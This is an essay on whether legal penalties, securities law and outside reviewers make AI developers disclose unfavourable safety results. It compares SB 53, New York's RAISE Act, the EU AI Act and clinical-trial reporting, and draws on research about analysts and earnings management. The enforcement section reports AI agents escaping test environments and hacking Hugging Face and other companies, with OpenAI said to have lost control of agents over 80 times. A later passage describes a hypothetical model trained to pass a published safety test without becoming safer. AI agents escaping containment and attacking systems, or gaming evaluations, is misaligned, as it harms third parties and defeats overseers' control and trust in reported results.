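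People have some reason to believe that only legal penalties make companies honest. Customers may not care about a hidden result if the danger falls on strangers, and those who do care have only a few other leading companies to switch to. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the promised model card, critics complained, but no authority could fine the company. A legal penalty can work even when customers don't care, but only if the law requires companies to disclose the result and somebody enforces it.

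### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its fines apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and decide whether to release a model. With each new model, they must also publish a "transparency report", which can take the form of a system card. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

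The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for making a materially false or misleading statement or for failing to publish a compliant report. Some omissions are therefore punishable. For example, if a company's framework led it to test whether a model helps people make weapons, a report that leaves out the result doesn't comply.

The duty has gaps, though. The law requires only summaries, so a company could write that its safeguards performed well overall and leave out the one language in which they failed. The state could call that misleading, but the law excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. The company also writes its own framework, so it largely decides which tests to run. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.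 Child safety and emotional dependence on chatbots mostly fall outside that definition, so much of Anthropic's 212-page card is voluntary.

The ban on misleading claims gives companies a reason to say less in voluntary statements. For example, an executive can avoid misleading anyone about catastrophic risk in interviews by never discussing it there.

The transparency reports are public, apart from redactions that protect things like trade secrets and security. The company must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it safely can, and keep the original text for five years. But its assessments of the risks from its internal use of models go to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally as a summary every three months. Only officials who need the summaries may see them, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law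 doesn't specify what companies should disclose about internal use, so an official may find it hard to tell whether anything is missing.

Earlier drafts of the law were tougher. An analysis for the California Legislature lists late changes that cut the maximum fine from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and made the internal assessments confidential. A July 2025 Assembly committee analysis describes a draft that required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't require any.

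New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the act's text, copies most of SB 53's reporting duties and its ban on misleading statements almost word for word, so it punishes the same omissions and has the same gaps. It also keeps internal-use reports confidential. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

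New York's law may be stronger in practice because it creates an office, which developers must fund, that can write further rules on reporting and publication. That office could, for example, require full results where the law now accepts a summary. Both state laws could face federal challenges. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

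The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, test a model itself and restrict its sale. The act explicitly lets the Commission fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives incomplete information in answer to a formal request, even if everything the company wrote was true.

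A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, and the public gets at most a summary. They also have independent evaluators test each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The report must describe how the company uses the model, including to develop other models, though Charnock and colleagues find the code as vague as SB 53 about the details.

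| | Can leaving out a bad result break the law? | Who sees the filing | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if it belongs in a required summary | The public, except for internal-use assessments, which only officials see | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, as in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, for example in answer to a formal request | The AI Office; the public sees at most a summary | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

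A single American fine is too small to deter the company that gains 20 million by hiding a result, even if detection is certain. If the company has a turnover of 20 billion, a European fine could reach 600 million. Hiding the result would lose money on average once the chance of a maximum fine exceeds 20/600, or about 3.3%. Regulators rarely start with the maximum, so the chance of a fine would probably have to be higher.

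### The first enforcement actions

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. SB 53 didn't cover the attack, and its author, Scott Wiener, considers that a mistake, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. For the most part, the law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or gets hurt. (The late changes to the bill also included narrowing some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.)

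Much of the complaint is about conduct. It accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and of ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI could have done all that and reported it honestly. On disclosure, the complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it used secure test environments and robust monitoring while breaking its own internal policies, and that it withheld information from the state's investigators.

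The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the others may be trivial, and the two counts may use different definitions. Still, this is good evidence for the power of law, because the public learned the larger number from a state investigation and had no way to count incidents that OpenAI kept to itself.

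Legal powers didn't get the state everything it wanted, either. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena served on 30 September. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. METR, which had no legal powers, got about 1,300 detailed records from OpenAI for its own investigation of the attack. Companies may well give more to an investigator they invited than to one preparing a lawsuit.

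OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 54 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation, the penalties would total at least $270,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations differently, for instance by treating each misleading communication separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices under court order, which would probably worry the company more.

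The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, so the investigations seem to be mainly about how the companies contain their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, which may hinder the investigations.

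Both cases could discourage disclosure, since they draw partly on incidents that the companies made public. If admitting an incident can lead to a lawsuit and years of investigation, while hiding it risks a fine of at most $1 million, a company's lawyers have a clear reason to advise hiding it. Authorities could reduce this problem by treating promptly reported incidents much more leniently.

### What a stock listing changes

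Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, only the state's attorney general can sue to recover fines for a bad safety report. Once a company sells shares to the public, investors who lose money can sue it too, and they have lawyers who look for such cases full time. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026.

The strictest liability applies to the registration statement, which a company files before it sells shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can recover losses if that document misstates an important fact, or omits one that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A system card is normally a separate document, so investors who sue over one would rely on Rule 10b-5, a general anti-fraud rule. They would have to show that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it.

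In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue over half-truths under Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements, but not when a company has said nothing. The court compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. An AI company that publishes nothing about its cyber tests is like the silent child, and one that publishes only the favourable results is like the child who mentions only dessert.

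Lyon and Maxwell's activist makes the same distinction, punishing companies that publish only good news and leaving silent ones alone. A listing could therefore push Anthropic towards fuller reports or shorter ones. SB 53 and the European code limit how much Anthropic could cut, because they make some parts mandatory, but it could still drop voluntary chapters.

Securities law gives statements of opinion limited protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. Suppose Anthropic wrote in a registration statement that its models were not close to replacing its researchers, and left out internal measurements that suggested otherwise. Investors could sue even if management sincerely believed the claim. Public readers can hardly check such a judgement,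 so the threat of having to produce the measurements in court could be quite valuable.

But securities law protects investors, so it covers only facts that matter to them. A failed test of the safeguards against biological weapons matters to a shareholder if it could lead to lawsuits, lost sales or new regulation, but a small chance of a catastrophe that would kill strangers in ten years may hardly affect the share price. Companies also tend to protect themselves from lawsuits with pages of general warnings, which is close to what Grossman feared disclosure laws would lead to.

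Listed companies also attract securities analysts, and Anthropic would presumably have many. These analysts would have a professional interest in anything that could hurt its revenue. They might press it about a safeguard that blocks too many paying customers, or about the cost of a lawsuit. They would have less reason to ask why a misalignment test had disappeared from the system card.

### Clinical trials

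Medicine has much longer experience with laws that require the publication of bad results. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not the treatment worked. They usually have a year after the trial finishes collecting its main data. The government can fine them more than $10,000 for each day they are late.

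*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, Lancet, 2020) checked all 4,209 trials that were due to report under the law's detailed rules, which took effect in 2017. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (41%) and had submitted results, on time or late, for 2,686 (64%). The government had not fined anybody, and the researchers thought poor compliance probably reflected this lack of enforcement.

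The study is evidence against the view that passing a law is enough, because more than a third of trials went unreported under a law that allowed a large fine but was never used to impose one. However, the odds of complying were about three times as high for drug and device companies as for universities, hospitals and similar sponsors, and sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few. Large companies have staff to handle such duties and need the regulator's approval for their next product. The leading AI companies are more like these companies than like a university hospital, so they may comply with formal duties fairly well even if fines are rare.

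The trials also provide a rough test of exposure without penalties. In February 2018 Goldacre's group launched a website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor, and adds up the fines that the government could have collected. DeVito and colleagues found no improvement in compliance after July 2018. There was no untracked group to compare with, so compliance might have been worse without the website, but the website's effect can't have been large.

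Enforcement remained light. In April 2021 the Food and Drug Administration sent its first formal notice of noncompliance, to Acceleron Pharma, and warned that fines could follow. A 2022 audit by the US health department's inspector general covered 72 trials funded by the government's own National Institutes of Health, with results due in 2019 and 2020. Only 35 had reported on time, and 25 had not reported at all.

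The tracker could at least identify the missing results, because sponsors also have to register their trials, normally near the start. Outsiders then know a trial exists before anyone knows whether the treatment works. AI companies have no such duty to register safety tests. Under SB 53, an outsider can compare a company's transparency report with its published framework and notice that a promised test is missing. But if the company runs an extra test, dislikes the result and never mentions it, outsiders have no public record to compare the report with. A register of safety tests, with each test entered before it begins, would make a tracker like Goldacre's possible for AI and reduce the doubt about whether a silent company has run a test at all.

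### Who finds the violations

A regulator can punish only the violations it knows about, and in corporate fraud it often learns of them from others. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The US securities regulator brought only about 7% of the cases to light, auditors about 10%, employees about 17% and the media 13%.

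California's case against OpenAI fits this pattern. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Xinhua reports that the complaint also includes METR's figure of about 700 agents. The state's subpoena came more than a month after METR's report. Outsiders found the attack and established much of what happened. The state could also demand a count of other incidents and ask a court for penalties.

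Regulators also need expertise that they often lack. Hirst and Hossain, lawyers at Jenner & Block, noted that California's attorney general was planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to enforce the state's new AI laws. A few specialists can't reread every company's system cards, but complaints from watchdog groups can help them decide where to look. For example, Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53.

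The laws themselves provide for such help. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state. It also bars companies from punishing employees who work on the risk of such incidents and report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Those employees are probably the best source of evidence about withheld results, because they may have run the tests. In Europe, a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to test models on its behalf.

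Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. They argue that the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is a little unfair to Hugging Face, whose security team noticed the attack on its systems, but much closer to the truth for Anthropic, which reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier.

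Nobody at Anthropic had noticed those break-ins at the time, so a heavier penalty for hiding incidents would not have exposed them before the company looked. Such a penalty might even have discouraged it from looking. An inspector who could search the records regularly would have had a better chance of finding them.

How much outside reviewers help depends on the size of the fine. Suppose hiding a result is worth 20 million to a company, a regulator working alone has a 2% chance of discovering it, and outside reviewers raise that chance to 5%. With a fine of 600 million, the expected penalty rises from 12 million to 30 million, so the company does better to publish. With a fine of 1 million, it rises from 20,000 to 50,000, and the company keeps the result hidden.

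## Do companies report more truthfully when more analysts watch them?

Listed companies already face large penalties for false accounts. If reviewers matter most where penalties are high, a listed company should report a little less truthfully after it loses a securities analyst. Economists can test this by comparing companies' accounts before and after the brokerage mergers that Hong and Kacperczyk used to show that analysts make more optimistic forecasts when they lose a competitor.

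### Accounts that flatter

Suppose a manufacturer delivers machines worth 100 in December, and its customers will pay in March. The company counts the 100 as this year's income, although no cash has arrived. Accountants call this gap between profit and cash flow an accrual. Accruals are legitimate and usually make accounts more informative, but they depend on judgement. If the manager expects customers to default on 10, the honest figure is 90. A manager who wants a better year can claim to expect defaults of only 2 and report 98, and nobody outside the company knows what the manager expected.

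Researchers can't see the honest figure either, so they estimate what a company's accruals would normally be, given its sales growth, its property and equipment, and the pattern in its industry that year. Suppose a company with assets of 1,000 reports a profit of 80 and a cash flow of 50, so its accruals are 30. If the estimate of its normal accruals is 10, the other 20 (2% of assets) are abnormal.

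Irani and Oesch (2013), in *Monitoring and Corporate Disclosure*, measured abnormal accruals that lowered profit as well as those that raised it, because managers can also hide profit in a good year and report it in a bad one. They compared 1,179 companies affected by 13 mergers between 1994 and 2005 with other listed companies. The affected companies lost about 1.1 analysts each relative to the others, and their abnormal accruals rose by about 3% of assets, or 2.5% after adjusting for lasting differences between companies.

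Irani and Oesch put the effect at about 12% of a standard deviation, which on a bell curve would move a company from 50th place out of 100 to about 55th, counting from the most reliable accounts. But 3% of assets is more than many companies earn in a year. Before the mergers, the average gap was 12% of assets and the median was under 5%, so a minority of companies with very large gaps pulled up the average. Those companies may also account for much of the rise, and some of them may just have unusual businesses that the prediction fits badly.

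The timing suggests that the mergers caused the effect. When Irani and Oesch pretended that each merger had happened a year earlier or later, the effect disappeared. They also found almost no change at companies that only one of the merging brokerages had covered.

They report that the effect appears only at companies with fewer analysts (about 12 on average) or weak shareholder rights, meaning that the company has many rules that protect its managers from takeovers and unhappy shareholders. Here are some of their estimates, with the 95% confidence intervals that their published figures imply:

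| Affected companies | Rise in abnormal accruals, % of assets | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5 | 0.2 to 4.8 |
| More analysts (about 30 on average) | 1.1 | −2.2 to 4.4 |
| Weak shareholder rights | 4.3 | 1.5 to 7.1 |
| Strong shareholder rights | 1.7 | −1.9 to 5.3 |

The intervals overlap too much to conclude that analysts have an effect only at companies with weaker shareholder rights. The effect at companies with strong shareholder rights could be zero or as large as at the others. The pattern is still what we would expect if analysts matter most where little else restrains managers.

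In ordinary regressions, companies with more analysts have slightly larger abnormal accruals, by 0.04% to 0.16% of assets for each additional analyst. One likely reason is that exciting new projects may both attract analysts and make a company's accruals harder to predict, so the pattern doesn't show that analysts make reporting less truthful.

After losing an analyst, companies also published annual reports that were about 2,500 words longer and somewhat harder to read. Irani and Oesch count both changes as a decline in quality, which is a reason to doubt that longer safety reports are better.

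Chen, Harford and Lin (2014), in *Do Analysts Matter for Governance?*, used a broader set of events, 46 brokerage closures and mergers between 2000 and 2010. Abnormal accruals at the affected companies rose by 7.8% of a standard deviation. For this result, they compared the same companies before and after these events without a control group, which weakens the evidence.

Chief executives whose companies lost an analyst got more excess pay and made worse acquisitions than those in control groups, mainly at companies that had few analysts to begin with. Both effects were larger if the lost analyst had been more critical of the company than most, or had worked for an independent research firm. Investors seem to have expected trouble, since they valued an extra dollar of cash inside an affected company about 33 cents less than before, and 59 cents less if the company had started with only about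 five analysts.

### More forecasts and more bad news

Other evidence suggests that companies become more open when they lose an analyst. In *Shaping Liquidity*, Balakrishnan, Billings and colleagues (2013) studied 43 brokerages that closed their research departments between 2000 and 2008, ending 4,429 analyst–company relationships. They examined whether the affected companies changed their "guidance", which is managers' voluntary forecasts of company earnings.

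Among companies that had issued forecasts before, 27.5% issued one in the quarter before they lost an analyst. Losing an analyst raised the chance of a forecast by 4.9 percentage points, and the chance stayed higher for about a year. Companies became about 16% more likely to announce that earnings would fall short of analysts' expectations, but no more likely to announce good news or confirm those expectations.

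Managers had a selfish reason to be frank. Earlier work by two of the same researchers found that a company's share price fell by between 1.1% and 2.6% when it lost an analyst this way, because ordinary investors worried that others knew more than they did. More guidance reassured them and made the shares easier to trade again. Companies increased their guidance much more after losing a highly rated analyst, and hardly at all after losing one who served only big institutions, which can do their own research.

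The difference between how much a company says and how truthful it is largely reconciles these results. Balakrishnan and colleagues counted voluntary forecasts, while Irani and Oesch measured how far companies' accounts departed from what the researchers would expect. A company could warn investors about a bad quarter and still be too optimistic about which customers will pay.

The two results may also come partly from different companies. Companies with particularly high discretionary accruals, the ones most likely to be manipulating their profits, increased their guidance less. So did companies that habitually met or beat analysts' expectations. Of the 769 companies with no history of giving guidance, only 27 started in the quarter after they lost an analyst. It seems that fairly open companies made up for the lost analyst by giving more guidance, while some of the others took advantage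 of the reduced scrutiny.

American companies have to report earnings under standard accounting rules, known as GAAP, but many also publish a "non-GAAP" figure that leaves out costs they consider unrepresentative. Leaving out the cost of a factory fire is reasonable, but leaving out wages paid in shares every year is much less so. Companies that lost an analyst became more likely to publish non-GAAP earnings. These figures also became less truthful, because the costs they left out were more often ones that would recur, which made them a worse guide to the future than before.

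This means that a safety report can become more complete but less accurate, or the reverse. If METR stopped testing a company's models, the company might publish more of its own results to reassure customers, including some bad ones, but readers would lose their best means of checking them. If a new reviewer started testing the models, the company might drop a test from its report only because the reviewer now publishes a better one. Anyone who counted disclosures would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had made the company more secretive.

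### When scrutiny moves the distortion

Managers can also raise profits without misstating the accounts. They can postpone a research project, cut advertising, or offer customers a discount to buy in December what they would have bought in January. The accounts will be accurate, but the company may be worse off. Researchers call this real earnings management. In a survey of 401 American financial executives by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 80% said they would cut spending in areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

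*Analyst Coverage and Real Earnings Management* (Irani and Oesch, 2014) used the same 13 mergers to test whether analysts affect this behaviour too. As before, companies that lost an analyst manipulated their accruals more, by about 9% of a standard deviation. But they manipulated their real operations less, mainly because they stopped holding down discretionary spending such as research. Both changes were larger at companies whose profits had been just above zero, where managers have a strong reason to avoid reporting a loss.

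The proposed explanation is that analysts make false accounting riskier but also put managers under pressure to hit a target every quarter. To meet the target, a manager cuts the research budget instead, which is harder for an outsider to recognise as manipulation. When an analyst leaves, the manager can go back to adjusting the accounts.

Chen and colleagues found that real manipulation rose by 7.3% of a standard deviation after companies lost analysts. This may not contradict Irani and Oesch's later paper, because the two papers measure manipulation differently. Chen and colleagues counted any departure from normal spending and production, in either direction, whereas Irani and Oesch counted only departures that raise profits. If a company's research spending rises from normal to well above normal after an analyst leaves, it counts as manipulating more by Chen and colleagues' measure but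 less by Irani and Oesch's. Irani and Oesch's later paper also has a control group for its result on real manipulation, so it is probably the better guide.

An AI company could respond to scrutiny in a similar way. Suppose reviewers pay close attention to one published test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Misreporting the score would be risky, so the company trains the model on very similar questions until it passes. The reported score is accurate but less useful, because the model may be no safer when someone phrases a request differently. Varying the tests or keeping some of them secret would make it harder to train for them.

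### Pollution and good works

Two studies of companies that lost analysts come closest to studying safety, because they look at behaviour that affects people outside the company. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Jing, Keasey and colleagues, 2024) examined 303 companies that lost analysts through 35 brokerage closures and mergers between 1999 and 2011. Compared with similar companies, their toxic chemical emissions rose by about 13% of a standard deviation, and the number of enforcement actions against them for breaking environmental rules rose by 7.3%.

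The emissions figures come from reports that the factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. If losing an analyst had mainly made companies less honest, reported emissions should have fallen. The rise suggests that the companies really polluted more, and the enforcement actions support this.

Jing and colleagues also found some evidence of how it happened. Analysts asked managers fewer environmental questions on conference calls. The companies spent less on the environment, filed fewer green patents and became less likely to tie executives' pay to environmental goals. The effect on emissions was larger at companies that had few analysts or got less attention from regulators. Jing and colleagues also cite a study by Bradley, Mao and Zhang, which found that monitoring by analysts makes workplaces safer.

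Seemingly in contrast, Adhikari (2016), in *Causal Effect of Analyst Following on Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that companies that lost analysts through closures and mergers went on to get higher scores for social responsibility. Adhikari argues that managers like to spend shareholders' money on good causes and that analysts discourage this. In interviews for a United Nations report, young analysts seemed unconvinced that most environmental and social issues mattered much to business.

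The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Adhikari's score is the number of strengths a ratings firm lists for a company in four areas (community, diversity, human rights and the environment), minus the number of concerns. A company that starts two charity programmes and pollutes more could gain two strengths and one concern, which would raise its score. Jing and colleagues point out that toxic emissions have a correlation of only −0.17 with the ratings firm's environmental score, so that score is a poor measure of how much a company pollutes.

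The findings still conflict somewhat, because the environment is one of the four areas and Jing and colleagues found that companies did less for it. They also note that research on analysts and social responsibility is mixed, with at least one study finding that analysts raise the scores. The emissions study is more relevant to safety reports, because it measures the harm a company does rather than a list of its good works. But Adhikari's result suggests that it matters who is watching. An analyst who sees safety research as an unnecessary expense might push a listed AI company to do less of it.

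### How far to trust the mergers

The studies have large samples, but they depend on only a few brokerage mergers. In the 2013 paper by Irani and Oesch, five of the 13 mergers account for 88% of the stocks that both brokerages had covered. Three mergers between October and December 2000 account for 43%. Technology shares were collapsing then, and a new American rule had just banned companies from giving information privately to favoured analysts. If either event affected large, heavily followed companies differently from the rest, researchers could mistake that difference for the effect of losing an analyst.

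Irani and Oesch checked whether their result depends on a few mergers. When they analyzed the 13 mergers separately, nine gave a positive estimate and four gave a negative one. The overall estimate stayed about the same when they left out the four mergers with the clearest positive effects, including the two largest from late 2000, so the result is less likely to be a fluke from that period.

Researchers have also used such mergers and closures to study credit ratings, share prices, investment, innovation and many other outcomes. If they test 20 outcomes that analysts don't affect, they should expect one to look statistically significant by chance, and that one is the easiest to publish. The main result on accruals passes the usual significance threshold by only a moderate margin. Several studies point the same way, but their agreement is less reassuring than usual because they share many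 of the same mergers and closures, and two have the same authors.

It is also hard to tell why the accounts got worse. Losing an analyst makes manipulation harder to detect, but it lowers the share price too, which could give managers a new reason to exaggerate profits. If the lower share price caused the change, the result is weak evidence about the effect of a reviewer who reads system cards and has no influence on investors.

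The companies in these studies were mostly large. Those in the 2013 paper averaged about 24 analysts, compared with 11 for the control group, and even the "low coverage" companies had about 12. So the paper can't directly show what happens when a company goes from two reviewers to one.

The studies also cover short periods. Irani and Oesch found that the effect on accruals was still there three years later, though somewhat smaller, and so was the loss of coverage. Chen and colleagues found no significant effects on pay, acquisitions or the value of cash after three years, by which time most of the companies they studied had regained their analysts. The two papers differ on how quickly analysts return, but in both the effect seems to last about as long as the loss of coverage.

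All of these events removed an analyst, and adding one may not have an equal and opposite effect. An analyst whose job is cut in a merger may have followed the company for years and known which questions its managers wanted to avoid. A new reviewer has to learn all that, and the company may not take them seriously until they have caught something.

### From thousands of companies to a handful

The finding that probably applies best to AI companies is that reviewers matter more when there are few of them. In their later paper, Irani and Oesch found a stronger effect at companies with fewer than five analysts, and hardly any AI company has more than a handful of reviewers with access. The results on critical and independent analysts suggest that losing an evaluator who is willing to annoy the company does more damage than losing a friendly one. The conference calls in the emissions study suggest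 that it helps when outsiders can question managers directly.

We can't infer the size of the effect on safety reports from the effect on company accounts. An analyst who exposes false accounts can cost a company a large part of its market value, while a blogger who notices a missing safety test usually causes it some embarrassment, so losing the blogger changes the company's incentives much less. But company accounts are audited before analysts see them, and most safety reports are published without an audit. If outsiders matter most where other checks are weak, a reviewer of safety reports could make more difference than an analyst. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

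The method doesn't transfer to AI safety reports either. There are too few AI companies to estimate what a normal safety report contains, the way researchers estimate normal accruals, or to average out luck. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, researchers would need about 1,100 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. Even if outside reviewers improved AI safety reports by that much, researchers couldn't reliably detect it by comparing five companies.

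## How much does each additional reviewer find?

Researchers can at least measure how much reviewers notice, which matters because reviewers who never notice an omission can't deter one.

### Gaps on the page

Some omissions are easy to spot with a good checklist. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied a checklist called STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM lists what readers need to know about a company's tests of whether its model can help with chemical and biological weapons. Two of the three researchers usually judged each test separately, all three met to settle disagreements, and the companies could object before the scores became final.

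At least one report covered 16 of the 23 items, fully or in part, and none covered the other seven. But each report on its own did much worse. Even for its best-documented test, OpenAI covered 11 of the 20 items that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. These were some of the gaps:

| Item | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts' scores on a virology test | Included | Included | Missing |
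| Margins of error on that test | Missing | Missing | Included |
| An example question from any test | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Full details of how testers got the best out of the model | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| What results would have changed the conclusion | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Some of these gaps matter a lot. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The last gap in the table may still be open, because eighteen months after the Opus 4 report, Mowshowitz was still asking Anthropic what score would have changed its mind.

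Readers can also notice what a report leaves out about the evaluators. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by AI developers and outside evaluators from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered various topics. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid, which 17 of the 20 reports didn't mention.

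*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

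The standard was deliberately demanding, so 34% isn't necessarily a disgrace. The scores also depend on who does the scoring. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another group, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, partly because it looked at more than the frameworks. (The organisation behind the 65 criteria, SaferAI, had also helped write the framework that came third.)

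Vague promises make later reviews harder. If a company writes that it "may consider" pausing development, nobody can catch it breaking that promise.

### Omissions that leave no gap

Readers can notice a missing margin of error because they know that a score should have one, but they don't know to look for an extra test that the company never mentioned.

Outsiders can find some problems, but only by doing new work. OpenAI's o3 report gave o3 and an older model, o1, both 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version that requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues note that SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI probably wasn't hiding anything. But a reader with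 only the report could not have known that o3 was better.

Outsiders can't check many safety claims, even if they are willing to run tests. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) collected 56 safety claims from the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Outsiders could test only 29 of them by questioning the models. Most of the others concerned internal workings or company tests that outsiders can't repeat.

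Stelling and colleagues had a similar problem with frameworks. The public could see that xAI had promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. But Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether a company with a thin framework was careful in private, or whether one with a detailed framework followed it. They concluded that finding out would take an independent audit.

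### What the tenth reader adds

Suppose a report has 100 omissions. Outside readers can't detect 40 of them, and each reader has a 30% chance of catching each of the other 60, so one reader finds 18 on average. If the readers work independently, the chance that all *n* of them miss any given one of the 60 is 0.7ⁿ, so together they find an average of 60 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ). Three readers find about 39 and ten find about 58, but no number of readers can find more than 60.

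Real readers aren't independent, because they tend to notice the same things. Suppose half of the 60 are easy, so that each reader catches 50% of them, and the other half are hard, so that each reader catches 10%. One reader still finds 18 on average, but extra readers add less. In a worse case, each reader catches 60% of the easy half and nobody ever notices the rest:

| Readers | Independent readers | Half are hard to spot | Nobody notices half |
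|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 31 | 28 | 25 |
| 3 | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| 5 | 50 | 41 | 30 |
| 10 | 58 | 50 | 30 |
| 20 | 60 | 56 | 30 |

In the worst case, the fourth reader already adds almost nothing. Adding a different kind of reader helps more than adding another similar one. In the middle case, two similar readers find 28 omissions. If the second is instead a specialist who catches 50% of the hard-to-find omissions and 10% of the easy ones, the pair finds 33.

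The overlap between two readers' lists gives a rough estimate of how many omissions are left. If two independent readers find 18 each, they should have about 5.4 in common, and 18 × 18 / 5.4 = 60, the true number of visible omissions. In the worst case they would have about 10.8 in common, and the same formula gives 30. So the method underestimates what is left when readers share blind spots, and it never counts the 40 omissions that no outsider can see. A funder could still take two nearly identical lists as a warning that a third reviewer of the same kind would probably add little.

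### Planted errors

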